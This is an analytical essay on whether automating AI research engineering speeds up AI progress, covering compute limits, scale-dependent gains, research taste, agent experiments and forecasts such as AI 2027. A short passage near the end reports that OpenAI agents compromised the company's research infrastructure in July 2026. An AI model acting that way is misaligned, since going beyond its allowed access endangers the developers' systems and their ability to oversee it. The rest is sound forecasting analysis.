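The column on bugs is the most relevant to automated implementation. Its estimates range from a 5% gain to a fivefold gain, partly because people meant different things by a bug. One researcher counted experiments that run perfectly but turn out to address a confused question as bugs, and expected large savings from avoiding them, though better coding alone would not catch them. People also disagreed about experimental design. One thought that almost perfect design "isn't that much better than what competent researchers already do", while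 another suspected that a few experiments produce most of the value and that the copies would find more of them.

Some work seemed to depend less on compute. One researcher said that fine-tuning uses little compute and that a shortage of talent limits it more than a shortage of chips, so AI workers could produce many more specialised models. Another would have most of the AI copies write training data for the next model.

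The interviews covered only five people, all from the interviewers' own professional networks, and Forethought thinks their views best represent researchers who expect fairly fast progress. Even so, most of them named the running time of experiments as the main limit. Four of the five still thought a speed-up of at least threefold was possible within a few years' worth of progress, and none expected limited compute to make AI labour useless.

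### Improvements that depend on scale

The history of successful ideas gives the strongest reason to think that small tests can't replace large ones. Epoch AI's newsletter essay gives the example of the Transformer, the attention-based design that replaced the older LSTM and is now used in language models. In runs of 10^15 arithmetic operations, a modern Transformer needed 6.3 times less compute than an LSTM to get the same result. In runs thirty times larger, it needed 26 times less. If the trend continued to 10^23 operations, about the size of the largest runs of 2025 according to the trend line used in the original study, the gain would be more than 20,000-fold.

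A small test may understate the value of such an improvement, so researchers could pass over it in favour of something that looks better in small models. Even after a company adopts it, most of the gain appears only when the company trains larger models. More experiments would not change that, because the gain depends on the compute used to train the final model. The essay therefore argues that past efficiency gains owe more to growing training runs, and less to research effort, than economic models of software progress have assumed.

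Josephson (2025) argues more strongly for large tests in *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?* He and his colleagues at the University of Chicago reviewed the methods used in several families of language models and tried some of them on a version of GPT-2 with 165 million parameters, about a ninth of the full size. Three methods that help at any scale together cut the compute needed for the same result by a factor of 3.5. Another method, multi-query attention, saves memory in large models but gave no training gain in this small one. Josephson credits the Transformer with gains of 10 to 50 times or more at large scale, and estimates that improvements like this, whose benefits depend on large amounts of compute, account for perhaps 99% of all efficiency gains.

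That estimate depends on how Josephson sorts the methods. He calls an improvement compute-independent if it helps in small models and helps at least as much in larger ones. The Transformer could meet this definition, because it was already about six times as efficient as the LSTM in runs of 10^15 operations. GPT-3's training run was hundreds of millions of times larger. Two small runs of different sizes would also have shown that the Transformer's gain grew with scale. Josephson tested the methods on only one size of model and relied on published work for other sizes.

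Other methods do seem to show no benefit in small models. Training GPT-2 on human feedback, or training it to reason before answering, would probably have been a waste of time. Conversely, Epoch AI cites Alex Paino, who worked on training OpenAI's GPT-4.5, as saying that many innovations look good at small scale and then disappoint at large scale. A lab that could implement ideas quickly but had few chips would generate more of these false leads, and could identify them only with large runs.

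Josephson also replies to Davidson's point that software progress has continued despite fewer near-frontier runs. He thinks people underestimate how large a "small" experiment has become at a leading company. A test on hundreds of high-end chips is small beside a full training run, but it uses far more compute than researchers had a few years ago. He thinks such middle-sized tests are probably enough to identify ideas that work at scale. If so, companies don't need constant full-size runs, but they can't do all of their research with tests that use very little compute.

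DeepSeek, a Chinese company with limited access to the best chips, used about 2.8 million chip-hours for the final training run of its model DeepSeek-V3, while Meta used nearly 31 million hours on more powerful chips for Llama 3.1 405B. A shortage of chips evidently did not prevent large efficiency gains. But Josephson notes that DeepSeek's most important methods work best in large models, so the company still needed substantial compute to develop and benefit from them.

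Improvements in training data may depend less on scale. According to the Epoch AI essay, AI capabilities improved over the preceding year without much growth in training compute, and better data explains this more easily than scale-dependent designs do. AI could do much of the work of improving data, including building practice environments for models. Nobody has established how far the benefits would continue without larger training runs.

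Experiments could narrow the disagreement. One proposal is to randomly assign researchers different compute budgets and compare how many useful improvements they find. Whitfill and Wu plan randomised trials to measure the elasticity. A second proposal is to repeat the comparisons of old and new designs at much larger sizes, and to vary the training data separately from the algorithms. A trial with small budgets would be fairly cheap, but would only show how researchers cope with scarce compute in small projects. Testing whether the results hold at the largest scale requires enough chips for a frontier training run, which very few organisations have.

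### A company with one week

Greenblatt and Lifland ask readers to imagine less labour instead of more. Their normal company has 4,000 research staff, ten million high-end chips and one year to work. Their slow company has only one week and 800 staff, none of them better than the median at today's leading AI companies. It gets 500 million chips for that week, so its total compute is about the same, but it has 625,000 chips per employee, compared with 2,500 in the normal company.

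Greenblatt, the main author, thinks the normal company would need at most about a tenth of its year to match the slow company's achievements. He then imagines an automated company with 200,000 AI workers, all as good as the world's best researchers, and 50 years of working time on the same total compute. The 50 years represent AI that thinks fifty times as fast as people. He argues that if the normal company is at least ten times as productive as the slow one, the automated company should be at least ten times as productive as the normal one, and his best guess is twenty times. Anyone who expects little from the automated company has to explain why adding labour would affect progress so much less than removing it.

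The production function offers one explanation. Greenblatt counts extra staff at a discount because people in large teams get in each other's way. After this discount, and leaving aside worker quality, the normal company has about 154 times as much labour as the slow one, and the automated company has about 162 times as much as the normal one. With equal weights on labour and compute and ρ = 0, the normal company achieves about 12 times as much as the slow one, and the automated company about 13 times as much as the normal one. With ρ = −0.4, the normal company achieves 37 times as much as the slow one, but the automated company achieves only 4 times as much as the normal one.

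A reader can therefore think the slow company would be hopeless without expecting much from the automated one. A company with 625,000 chips per employee badly needs people, while the automated company, with one chip per worker, may not. Greenblatt and Lifland discuss the same possibility using the example of a wheat field, where a hundred times less water greatly reduces the yield but a hundred times more adds little. They doubt that this matters much for AI, because research has stayed productive through such large changes in compute. Their argument thus relies on the same history as before, and is weaker if near-frontier experiments are the scarce input.

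They also ask why today's researchers should happen to be at the point where more labour stops helping. Aliens who had our chips but thought fifty times more slowly than we do could make the same argument against speeding up their own research, and they would be wrong. Davidson answers that the aliens would see that they had more chips than they could use and wouldn't ask for others, whereas human researchers do ask for more. This is a fair point, but it shows only that compute is valuable now. Even the aliens could probably use extra chips for automatic searches through thousands of designs, so demand for chips doesn't prove that labour has nearly stopped helping.

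The comparison is also hard to judge because a real company given 500 million chips for one week would waste most of them. Its methods depend on training runs that last for months and on people having time to read the results. Greenblatt and Lifland ask readers to ignore such problems. A slow company that had always worked this way would have automated its searches long ago and would do better, though nobody can say by how much. Similarly, the automated company would need time to adapt to its shortage of chips.

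In the automated company, AI also does all of the research. If AI took over only the implementation, the company would gain fast programmers but would still have only the judgement of 4,000 people working for one year. Its speed-up would be smaller than Greenblatt's twentyfold guess even if compute didn't limit it.

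## How far waiting, ideas and judgement cap the speed-up

Even if code took no effort to write and chips were unlimited, a laboratory would still have to wait for experiments to finish, think of things worth testing and judge the results. The limit from waiting is the easiest to calculate, because it depends only on how long the runs take and how many must happen one after another.

### Ten runs in a row

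Suppose a project needs ten training runs of three days each, and researchers can't plan a run until they have seen the previous result. Between runs, they need a day to read the result, choose the next experiment and code it. The runs take 30 days and the nine gaps take nine more, so the project lasts 39 days. If coding fills half of each gap, instant coding cuts the project to 34.5 days, which is 1.13 times as fast. Even if AI did everything in the gaps instantly, the project would still take 30 days, which is only 1.3 times as fast.

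Coding takes up a larger share of a project when runs are short. With three-hour runs, the same project lasts about ten days, and instant coding cuts that to just under six. When runs take three days, a laboratory gains more by shortening them than by speeding up coding. Cutting each run to a day, perhaps by using a smaller model, would reduce the project from 39 days to 19.

A laboratory with spare chips can also guess ahead, running possible next experiments before it has the current result. Suppose each result leads to one of three possible next experiments. If the laboratory runs an experiment alongside all three possible successors, it completes two steps in three days. The project then takes five rounds and four gaps, or 19 days, and uses 20 runs instead of ten. Each round requires coding four experiments and discarding two, so automated implementation makes this approach more practical.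 But the number of runs rises steeply with each further step guessed ahead, and doing all ten steps at once would take 29,524 runs. Guessing ahead also fails whenever a result suggests an experiment that nobody had thought of.

### How much research can happen at once

Guessing ahead is one way to divide research into parts that can go on at the same time. In *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, Trammell (2026), head of economics at Epoch AI, argues that the available ways of dividing and recombining work limit how much research effort can be used at once. Trammell contrasts research with manufacturing, where a company with twice the workers, machines and materials can make twice as many goods by repeating the same process. Two research teams that discover the same algorithm achieve little more than one team would.

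Standard economic models allow for diminishing returns to extra researchers, but they assume that doubling the number of researchers speeds up progress by the same proportion however many there already are. Trammell's counterexample is a factory that makes robots. No number of today's engineers could double its productivity in ten minutes, because they have to find improvements, make them and test them, probably several times over. An accurate simulator of the production line would help, since engineers could test many changes at once.

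He calls such tools, along with the means of coordinating workers and combining their results, parallelization technology. In his model, effective research effort is the smaller of the effort available and the effort this technology can absorb. For example, if a laboratory's methods can absorb only 1,000 researchers, employing 100,000 brings no further gain until the methods improve.

AI could greatly improve these methods. New copies of a model can start with the same knowledge, without years of training, and can share code and experiment logs. Trammell cites Anthropic's agent teams, which coordinate many AI agents on one project, as an early example. He thinks the move from human to machine researchers could cause a large one-time increase in how many workers research can use. After that, raising the limit would take more research, and only technical advances such as faster chips would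 shorten a single chain of runs. Copies of one model also tend to share biases. Trammell suggests that a hundred Einsteins might have advanced quantum mechanics more slowly than one Einstein and one Bohr, though he expects that further training could eventually make AI teams more varied than human ones.

If AI automated all research, the effect of these limits would depend on how quickly parallelization technology improved. If it kept up with the growth in research effort, the limits would make no difference. If it improved more slowly, progress would accelerate less, or would settle at a faster but steady rate. Researchers have barely studied which of these is likely, though Trammell thinks a shortage of research effort has usually been the tighter limit. He proposes giving ever larger groups of agents a fixed problem, such as training a small language model faster, to see when extra agents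 mostly repeat one another's work. One hint comes from Amazon's search for faster kernels, which was limited more by testing than by the number of agents, even though the work was easy to divide.

Coordination is easier while AI only implements people's ideas, because there are far fewer workers. *Research acceleration* (OpenAI, 2026) reports that in mid-August 2026 OpenAI's research organisation used 3.1 eight-hour days of agent time for every day of human work, and that more researchers than before were running four or more agents at once. At that scale, the main difficulty is that one person has to keep track of several projects.

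### Scarce ideas or routine engineering

In *Automating AI Research* (May 2026), Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark writes that most progress in AI comes from unglamorous engineering. Researchers mostly take a system that works, enlarge part of it, see what breaks, fix it and scale it up again. Much of the remaining work is repeating experiments with different settings. He counts the Transformer among the rare exceptions, along with mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their parameters for each word. He doubts that AI can yet invent radical new ideas, but thinks that even fairly uncreative AI could keep improving itself, though more slowly.

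Clark's evidence on creativity was limited. In one project, mathematicians had a Gemini model attempt about 700 open problems. It solved 13, and they considered one of the solutions mildly interesting. AI has since gone further in mathematics. Naam's *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* cites OpenAI's report of an AI-generated proof that resolves the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. That would be an extraordinary result, but mathematicians had already posed the question, and a computer can check a proof far more easily than a laboratory can test a new way to train large models.

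Greenblatt also thinks machine learning depends less on deep ideas than mathematics does. On the Dwarkesh Podcast, he said its most important ideas, such as scaling laws, are easy to explain. Improvements also tend to add up without interfering, and researchers can see when they are halfway to a goal, which a mathematician working on a proof often can't. The host, Dwarkesh Patel, replied that researchers may have found all the easy ideas by 2030. Even an idea that is easy to explain may have been hard to find.

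They also discussed reinforcement learning on chains of thought, which trains a model to reason in writing before it answers. Greenblatt thinks somebody could probably have used it to get interesting results in mathematics with GPT-3, years before companies released reasoning models. When Patel asked why the many researchers trying to make models reason in 2022 had not succeeded, Greenblatt blamed a mixture of bugs, poorly chosen settings and a lack of compute to make up for them. If he is right, faster and more reliable implementation would have led to a major advance sooner. But the researchers also needed good intuitions about which settings to try, and they would not have got those from better programming or a grand new theory.

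Clark is probably right about how researchers spend most of their time, but most of the progress may come from other work. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* extrapolated efficiency gains to the largest training runs and attributed most of the gain there to only two changes. If a few unusual ideas bring most of the gains, AI that does the routine work thirty times faster will soon have little left to improve until somebody has another such idea. Faster engineering would still bring the benefits sooner, because engineers have to make such ideas work in large models.

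For now, companies don't seem short of things to try. Anthropic says its staff have far more ideas than the company can pursue. When implementation takes little effort, choosing among those ideas and recognising when one has failed become a larger part of the work. People in the field call this skill research taste.

### Agents that could do the engineering but not the research

In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested this kind of judgement. They took one research question from each of two papers that were not yet public and were under submission to NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference. One question was about the personas that language models adopt. The other was how to detect when a model that makes predictions from tables is given data unlike the data it started with. For each question, an agent running Claude Opus 4.8 had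 six days, $3,000 of model use and time on rented GPUs to write a paper worthy of the conference. The researchers who wrote the original papers, and had spent months on the same questions, then graded the results.

The agents did all the engineering. They repaired rented machines that kept crashing, ran hundreds of experiments and assembled complete papers. The researchers had to fix only one technical fault, in the software that ran the agents. When Kirgis and colleagues surveyed their collaborators beforehand, nine of the eleven who answered the question expected the agents to get stuck on errors they couldn't resolve.

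The original authors still rejected both papers, scoring one 2 out of 6 and the other 1. They found the agents' first ideas reasonable and similar to their own early approaches. The agents went wrong by testing those ideas on small, artificial or hand-picked data and giving up on them too soon. The agent working on personas had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. The other agent rejected six approaches within fourteen hours and then wrote a paper arguing that the kind of detector it had been looking for could not exist.

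Both agents could have recovered from these mistakes. Their AI reviewers pointed out many of the faults the human graders later found, and their review system never accepted either paper. The agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims, and both finished with more than half of their model budget unspent. Kirgis and colleagues repeated the question about tables with GPT-5.6 Sol and OpenAI's own agent software. This agent found some real-world data but otherwise failed in much the same way, and it used up its $3,000 in just over two days.

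Two questions are a small sample. The graders knew that AI had written the papers, and they may have preferred the approaches they had taken themselves. Some of the lead researchers are known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself into a runaway superintelligence, and they acknowledge that this could have affected the study's design. The researchers couldn't test Anthropic's strongest model because Anthropic limits that model's abilities in AI research. Still, grading bias alone is unlikely to explain such low scores.

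The experiment is less discouraging for a laboratory that automates only implementation, because its researchers would still make the important decisions. The agents went wrong at a few points, mainly by trusting a weak test, stopping their exploration early or carrying on after bad reviews. A researcher who checked on them once a day might have caught most of these mistakes. But checking also takes time, and one grader found it "impossible to quickly distill what is noise and what is important" in the agent's paper.

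### OpenAI's research intern

People at OpenAI still set the research priorities and judge which ideas and results to pursue. In September 2026 the company announced that, by its own measurements, it had an automated research intern, which it defines as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. But very little of what its agents write is high-level planning.

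OpenAI used an AI classifier to judge how its researchers' tasks turned out. Over six months, more than half of the successful tasks that would have taken a person four to eight hours involved at least one human intervention. The words "under human direction" are therefore important to the definition. An agent can contribute to several days' worth of work without being able to do it alone.

Naam, a technology writer who doubts that AI will improve itself explosively, focused on what the agents did without help. As he reads OpenAI's chart, they succeeded unaided on 86% of tasks that would take a person less than 15 minutes. He estimates that their unaided success rate was 80% on tasks of roughly 15 minutes. Based on general benchmark scores, he would have expected GPT-5.6 Sol to achieve that rate on tasks of about four hours, 16 times as long.

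Naam acknowledges that this isn't a like-for-like comparison. Benchmark tasks usually come with complete instructions and a clear test of success, while a researcher may leave much of the plan unstated and correct the agent along the way. Some interventions may therefore happen because working this way is convenient, not because the agent failed. Even so, the gap is a good reason not to assume that an agent can work alone in a laboratory for as long as it can on a benchmark.

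An agent can save researchers time even if it needs help. Suppose it takes on a task that would take a researcher six hours, and needs two interventions and a final check that together take 40 minutes of the researcher's time. The researcher could in principle get through nine such tasks in the time one used to take. The gain would be smaller if the agent got stuck in the evening and waited until morning, or if the researcher needed time to remember each project. Choosing the nine tasks would also take as long as before. OpenAI expects the tasks that are hardest to automate to take up more of its researchers' effort and become the important bottlenecks.

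Anthropic seems to be in a similar position. Naam notes that in the company's own chart of its research, AI collaborates on or leads more than 90% of the tasks but completes none autonomously. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) draws on eleven weeks of access to the company's data and staff. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that METR found researchers used AI mostly as an assistant, but saw signs that fully autonomous work would soon play a larger role. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, said in a statement included in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) that METR had also concluded that AI can't yet make the most important contributions to model training on its own. Readers can't check much of this, because Anthropic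 redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

### Lambert's brakes

Nathan Lambert, a machine learning researcher, predicted in 2025 that judgement would hold research back. He was responding to AI 2027, a scenario by Daniel Kokotajlo and others in which AI makes research many times faster within a few years. Lambert argued in Interconnects' *State of play of AI progress* that such speed-ups would require compute efficiency and implementation to be the only bottlenecks. He agreed that both matter, but thought research depends more on looking through data, building intuitions and launching "yolo runs", ambitious training runs that researchers start on a hunch.

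One of his examples comes from his own work on the Tülu 3 models. He and his colleagues added a small set of artificial data to teach the model to follow instructions, and found that the data also improved the model's mathematics and reasoning. He calls this a lucky find that nobody could have reached by steadily improving a score. He expected AI to be good at rapid trial and error on narrow measures, such as training loss, and much worse at noticing that a model's general manner had gone wrong, for which he cites a version of GPT-4o that became excessively flattering.

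The Tülu example is ambiguous. The team had a different purpose, but they found the wider benefit because they tested the model on more than instruction-following. An AI that tries hundreds of small datasets and runs every available test on each would probably make more discoveries like this. Changes in a model's manner support Lambert's argument better, because a laboratory can't easily score them.

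A commenter who expects a rapid intelligence explosion replied that Lambert was wrong about where the large speed-ups come from. In AI 2027, automating all the coding makes research only about five times faster, and the commenter thought even that was too high. The larger speed-ups come later, from AI that outperforms people at the whole of research, including the messy parts. The commenter describes the scenario fairly, but also concedes Lambert's main point about automating implementation alone. The remaining dispute is over how soon AI could acquire the judgement he describes.

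Lambert also expected organisational limits. He argued that computing power is so scarce at the leading companies that they wouldn't give automated researchers free use of billions of dollars' worth of it. They would use most of it for fairly safe improvements to the next model, and people and AI would still do research together. The commenter answered that successful automated researchers would pay for themselves by making models cheaper to run. But that argument holds only if the automated researchers make fast progress, and companies would have to commit the chips before knowing whether they will.

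Lambert's description of joint work fits what OpenAI reported a year later, although the company provided plenty of computing power for agents under human direction. By mid-August 2026, its median researcher, ranked by agent use, was using agents worth more than $600 a day at public prices, and the top tenth were using more than $7,000 worth.

Safety concerns have also caused organisational delays. In July 2026 OpenAI discovered that agents had compromised its research infrastructure, and it paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. On 7 August it placed further security restrictions on its Astra model. Over the next week, the number of chips working on Astra-class models fell by 59% in the training work that OpenAI analysed, but increased use by other models offset about 85% of the drop. OpenAI's figures don't show whether researchers learned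 as much from this other work.

### What better models would loosen

Better models would help most with judgement. *Quickly, There's No Time*, a November 2026 commentary by thezvi, describes research taste as the limit people discuss most, because human researchers still have better ideas and choose among them better. AI judgement already shows some signs of improvement. Kirgis and colleagues got better papers from the same model when they let it reason for longer. Greenblatt thinks AI can match mediocre machine learning researchers, although he adds that mediocre researchers aren't much help.

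Companies can also train an AI's judgement to some extent. The AI can predict how a small training run will turn out, see the result and learn from its mistake. The reviewers in the experiment by Kirgis and colleagues might also provide training, since they recognised faults that the agents failed to correct. But both papers were bad, so the experiment couldn't show whether the reviewers would have recognised a good one.

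Decisions about the largest training runs will probably be the hardest for AI to learn. Greenblatt calls them the least verifiable part of AI research, because a company gets only a few attempts. He expects skills from small experiments to carry over reasonably well, and companies can train smaller flagship models to get more attempts. But nobody has tested how well those skills carry over, so slow training runs may also limit how quickly AI acquires good judgement about the largest runs.

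The supply of ideas would probably grow too, since a better model can connect more of the literature and propose more varied experiments. How much that helps depends on whether the next large gains need a new way of thinking or a better choice among known options. METR saw no evidence of major obstacles in algorithms, computing power or data over the next twelve months, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). But METR changed its view of the obstacles several times during the assessment and has little confidence in this conclusion.

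Waiting time would change least. A better model can skip experiments whose results it can predict, stop bad runs early and find ways to learn from shorter runs. If it could skip four of the ten runs in the earlier example and needed no time between the others, the project would take 18 days instead of 39. The six remaining runs would have to take four hours each for the project to finish in one day.

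## How much faster engineering speeds up AI progress as a whole

Several forecasters have tried to estimate how much faster AI would improve if engineers worked faster, given the limits from compute, waiting and judgement. Their estimates rest on guesses about how much each input matters, but in all of them engineers have to become several times faster before AI progress doubles.

### Greenblatt's conversion

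In 2025, Greenblatt considered AI that succeeds about half the time on self-contained engineering tasks that take an AI company's staff eight hours. He guessed that it would make engineers about twice as fast once they had adapted to it, and thought it very unlikely to make them more than four times as fast. He then estimated how this would affect AI progress.

Engineering is only part of research labour, so he assumed that making engineering X times faster is as good as making all labour X^0.7 times faster. Labour is only one input to software progress, so he assumed that making all labour Y times faster speeds up software progress by Y^0.6. Software progress accounts for a share s of AI progress, and the rest, mainly larger training runs, continues at its old pace. Together these assumptions give:

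overall speed-up = (1 − s) + s × X^(0.7 × 0.6)

Greenblatt's central guess for s was 55%, and he thought it was probably below 65%. The table shows the results for both shares.

| Engineering speed-up | Software progress speed-up | Overall, if s is 55% | Overall, if s is 65% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.34 | 1.19 | 1.22 |
| 4 | 1.79 | 1.43 | 1.51 |
| 10 | 2.63 | 1.90 | 2.06 |
| 60 | 5.58 | 3.52 | 3.98 |

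Greenblatt estimates that AI progress as a whole would speed up by a factor of 1.2 if engineers were twice as fast and 1.5 if they were four times as fast. The 1.5 fits a share of 65% better than one of 55%. He also converts a fivefold software speed-up into an overall speed-up of 3.6, which is what a 65% share gives (0.35 + 0.65 × 5), while a 55% share would give 3.2 (0.45 + 0.55 × 5). He doesn't explain the difference, but he describes his estimates as charitable to people who expect large speed-ups, so he probably used the highest share he considered likely.

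He has also given less charitable estimates. In late 2025, he suggested in Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* that making engineers effectively ten times faster might speed up AI progress by only about 70%. With a 55% share, that lowers the combined exponent from 0.42 to about 0.36.

The formula has no upper limit, and Greenblatt meant it for moderate speed-ups. If only engineering became much faster, a shortage of research scientists' time would eventually hold progress back. For engineers who are 60 times faster, he expected engineering alone to speed up software progress about 3.5 times, instead of the 5.6 times in the table.

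He also estimated the path to large speed-ups in a second way. He assumed that AI already made progress 1.05 times as fast, and that a superhuman coder was five years away at the current pace and would raise this multiplier to 3.6. If the amount above 1 grows exponentially, the multiplier reaches 1.14 after 1.3 years' worth of progress at the current pace and 1.24 after two. Faster progress also brings the later stages forward, so the superhuman coder arrives after about three and a half years instead of five, but AI progress still doesn't double in speed until about the third year. Most of the acceleration comes shortly before coding is fully automated, so a company's engineers could be much faster for years while its overall progress speeds up only slightly.

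Greenblatt estimated a roughly 15% chance that his eight-hour AI would more than double the pace of AI progress. Nearly half of that came from possibilities his formula leaves out, such as AI producing large amounts of better training data.

By April 2026 he had changed the conversion. In Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, he starts from the speed of all research labour, including meetings and thinking, and raises his estimate of software's share to two thirds:

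overall speed-up = 1/3 + 2/3 × (labour speed-up)^0.55

Staff who are four times as fast then make AI progress about 1.75 times as fast, and doubling its pace takes staff who are about 5.3 times as fast. Greenblatt thinks exponents from 0.3 to 0.7 are somewhat plausible. Over that range, staff who are four times as fast make progress 1.3 to 2.1 times as fast, and doubling its pace takes staff who are 3.7 to 21 times as fast. We can therefore use this conversion to rule out a thirtyfold gain from faster engineering much more confidently than to distinguish a 30% gain from a doubling.

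### How AI 2027 reached a factor of five

*Takeoff Forecast* (Kokotajlo and Lifland, 2025), a supplement to the AI 2027 scenario, estimated that a superhuman coder would make software progress five times faster. Greenblatt started from that estimate to get the 3.6 used in the calculation.

Kokotajlo and Lifland set a high bar for the superhuman coder. An AI company must be able to run 30 agents for every human researcher using 5% of its compute, and each agent must finish coding tasks 30 times as fast as the company's best coder. Given the number and quality of the agents, they guess that coding would go about 100 times faster. People would still think of experiments, set priorities and interpret results, and everyone would still wait for runs to finish.

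By Amdahl's law, this would speed up a project fivefold only if coding took up about 81% of the project's time. Kokotajlo and Lifland instead attribute most of their speed-up to a company making better use of its chips when coding labour is abundant.

| Effect of the superhuman coder | Assumed factor |
|---|---|
| Moving chips quickly to the most valuable project | 1.5 to 3 |
| Running smaller experiments, and choosing research that needs less compute | 1.2 to 2 |
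| Catching bugs in advance, stopping runs early and using chips more fully | 1.2 to 2 |
| Testing more variables in each experiment | 1.1 to 1.5 |
| Blind spots shared by all copies of the AI | 0.8 to 1 |

The first row has the largest effect. Suppose a company divides its chips equally among five projects. Giving them all to the best project today might make it only about 1.5 times as fast, because the chips would be mostly idle while people wrote the next experiment. If coding took almost no time, the project could go nearly five times as fast. But the other four projects would stop, so the company's overall progress would double only if the best project was worth twice as much as the average one. The size of this effect therefore depends on how well people can tell which project is best, and a superhuman coder might not have that kind of judgement.

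Combining the ranges gives a speed-up of 5.8x, with a 90% interval from 3.4x to 10x. Kokotajlo and Lifland lowered this to 5x after weighing factors they had left out. A superhuman coder could also build training environments and would help somewhat with choosing experiments, but there might be bottlenecks they hadn't thought of. They call the result "just a guess".

There is some evidence that this method overestimates the speedup. When Kokotajlo and Lifland extended the list to an AI that does all of the research, the factors multiplied to 417. Two methods based on surveys gave about 25, and Kokotajlo and Lifland trusted those more. Forethought's 2024 interviews with five researchers also produced a gap. The researchers' estimates for separate improvements multiplied to about 14 on average, while their direct estimates of how much faster AI progress would be averaged about 5. Part of that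 gap exists because the direct question also covered progress from larger training runs. But separate improvements often save the same time or the same chips, and multiplying them counts the saving twice. For example, if an AI stops a run early, making that run smaller saves no compute in the hours already cut. The true figure for a superhuman coder could easily be two or three.

### Newman's objection

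Steve Newman, a software engineer who posts as snewman, raised a broader objection to AI 2027 in 2025. Besides designing, coding and analysing experiments, companies building a model have to collect and clean data, write evaluations, manage training runs, test for safety and try out the model to see how it behaves. Newman argued that very large speed-ups are possible only if AI accelerates almost all of this work. He noted that people trying to make complex systems faster often run into Amdahl's law even when they aim only to double the speed.

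He gave an example with 200 activities, each at least 0.1% of the work. If AI is far better than people at 150 of them and somewhat better at another 40, but doesn't help with the last 10, those 10 still take at least 1% of the original time. The whole process can then go at most 100 times faster.

AI 2027 had already answered a simpler form of this objection. It described an AI that chose experiments extremely well but could not implement them any faster. It argued that progress could more than double even if implementation took half of researchers' time, because each experiment would teach them more. Newman replied that this treats progress as the product of two factors, whereas in a process with many different activities, being excellent at one often can't make up for being slow at another.

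Greenblatt defended the forecast by pointing to how it defines its milestones. An AI counts as a superhuman AI researcher only when it can do the whole job of the best human researchers, including whatever would otherwise be the bottleneck. Similarly, a superhuman coder has to handle every coding task that would hold up the work. An AI 2027 author agreed and said their analysis already took such bottlenecks into account. Newman accepted that his point about Amdahl's law had depended largely on a misunderstanding of the milestones.

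According to this reply, a few tasks that resist automation would delay the milestone rather than reduce the speed-up. Until then, the company would have AI that does most of the coding without the full benefit. Newman still thought the forecast allowed too little time for this. Greenblatt also conceded that the need for different kinds of work would limit the gain from a superhuman coder, which by definition leaves part of the research to people, but he doubted that this would change the forecast much. The reply is therefore strong for AI that can do everything, but it adds no support for the fivefold figure for coding alone.

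Anthropic's shortage of human code reviewers is a small case of what Newman described. The company called the shortage a textbook example of Amdahl's law, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*.

### The AI Futures model and the last few tasks

In December 2025 the AI Futures Project replaced its earlier forecasts with a model that includes both experiment compute and partly automated coding. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) uses an easier milestone, the automated coder. A company with one could remove all its human coders and still progress as fast as it would have with them and no AI.

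In the discussion below the post, a commenter who had gone through the model with two of the team summarised its equations. The model divides coding into many tasks that can hardly replace one another. If G is the amount of labour on each task, whether from people or AI, then:

coding labour = (average of G^(−2))^(−1/2)

The negative power means that a shortage on any task sharply lowers the total. The model then takes roughly the square root of coding labour, because adding workers helps less than making the same workers faster. It combines the result with experiment compute, using a formula like the earlier one with a ceiling, with ρ at about −0.155. Finally, it multiplies the amount of experimentation by research taste.

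Under these equations, partial automation might have little effect. The table is for the case where all coding tasks start with equal labour, AI does some of them instantly at no cost, people move to the rest, and compute stays fixed and has the same weight as coding.

| Share of coding tasks done by AI | Equivalent speed-up of coders | Increase in experimentation |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.7 times | 1.3 times |
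| 90% | 5.6 times | 2.2 times |
| 99% | 32 times | 4.5 times |

Automating half of all tasks increases experimentation by about 30%, while going from 90% to 99% automation doubles it. A company can therefore automate most of its coding before it gets most of the benefit, which is close to what Newman had in mind.

The forecasters are very uncertain how much unlimited coding labour would speed up research. According to the commenter's summary, their 90% interval runs from a factor of 2 to a factor of 201. The upper end would allow the thirtyfold speed-up that Greenblatt once suggested, while at the lower end research would only go twice as fast.

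In the model, a one-time increase in research effort also speeds up software progress only temporarily, because each further improvement takes more research than the last. If AI doubles research effort once, software at first improves twice as fast. Growth then drifts back towards its old rate, although the software stays ahead of where it would have been. A lasting doubling requires research effort to keep growing faster than before, for example because AI keeps improving. The forecasters had overlooked this in their 2025 timelines model, where they assumed that a twofold gain from AI would double the growth rate for as long as the gain lasted.

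Correcting this was one reason their forecasts moved later. With Eli Lifland's median settings, the superhuman coder came about five years later than in the comparable earlier forecast. About two of those years came from lower estimates of the effects of automation before that point. The earlier estimates were too high partly because they left out diminishing returns and partly because a bug and an optimistic assumption inflated the gains from early AI. Adding experiment compute to the model accounted for about one year, slower expected growth in compute and staff for another, and changes to other settings for the last.

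#### Using coders' speed to forecast automation

The December model estimated when coding would become fully automatic mainly from METR's time horizon, the length of task that AI can complete at a given rate of success. The team had to guess what horizon would correspond to an automated coder, and the commenter thought that even the lowest guess, a horizon of about three years, was far too demanding. He also pointed out that nobody knows how a longer horizon translates into faster research. Daniel Kokotajlo wrote that he would prefer to extrapolate measurements of how much AI speeds up coders, if anyone had a good series of them. A comment on *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) makes the same point.

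In August 2026, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Brendan Halstead added this method in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, along with another based on AI companies' revenue. They subtract 1 from the uplift from AI, since an uplift of 1 means no benefit. This excess grows roughly exponentially while full automation is still far off. For example, if AI makes coders 1.5 times as fast today and the excess doubles every eight months, they'll be twice as fast after eight months, three times as fast after sixteen and five times as fast after two years. In the full model, the excess doubles faster as AI takes over more tasks.

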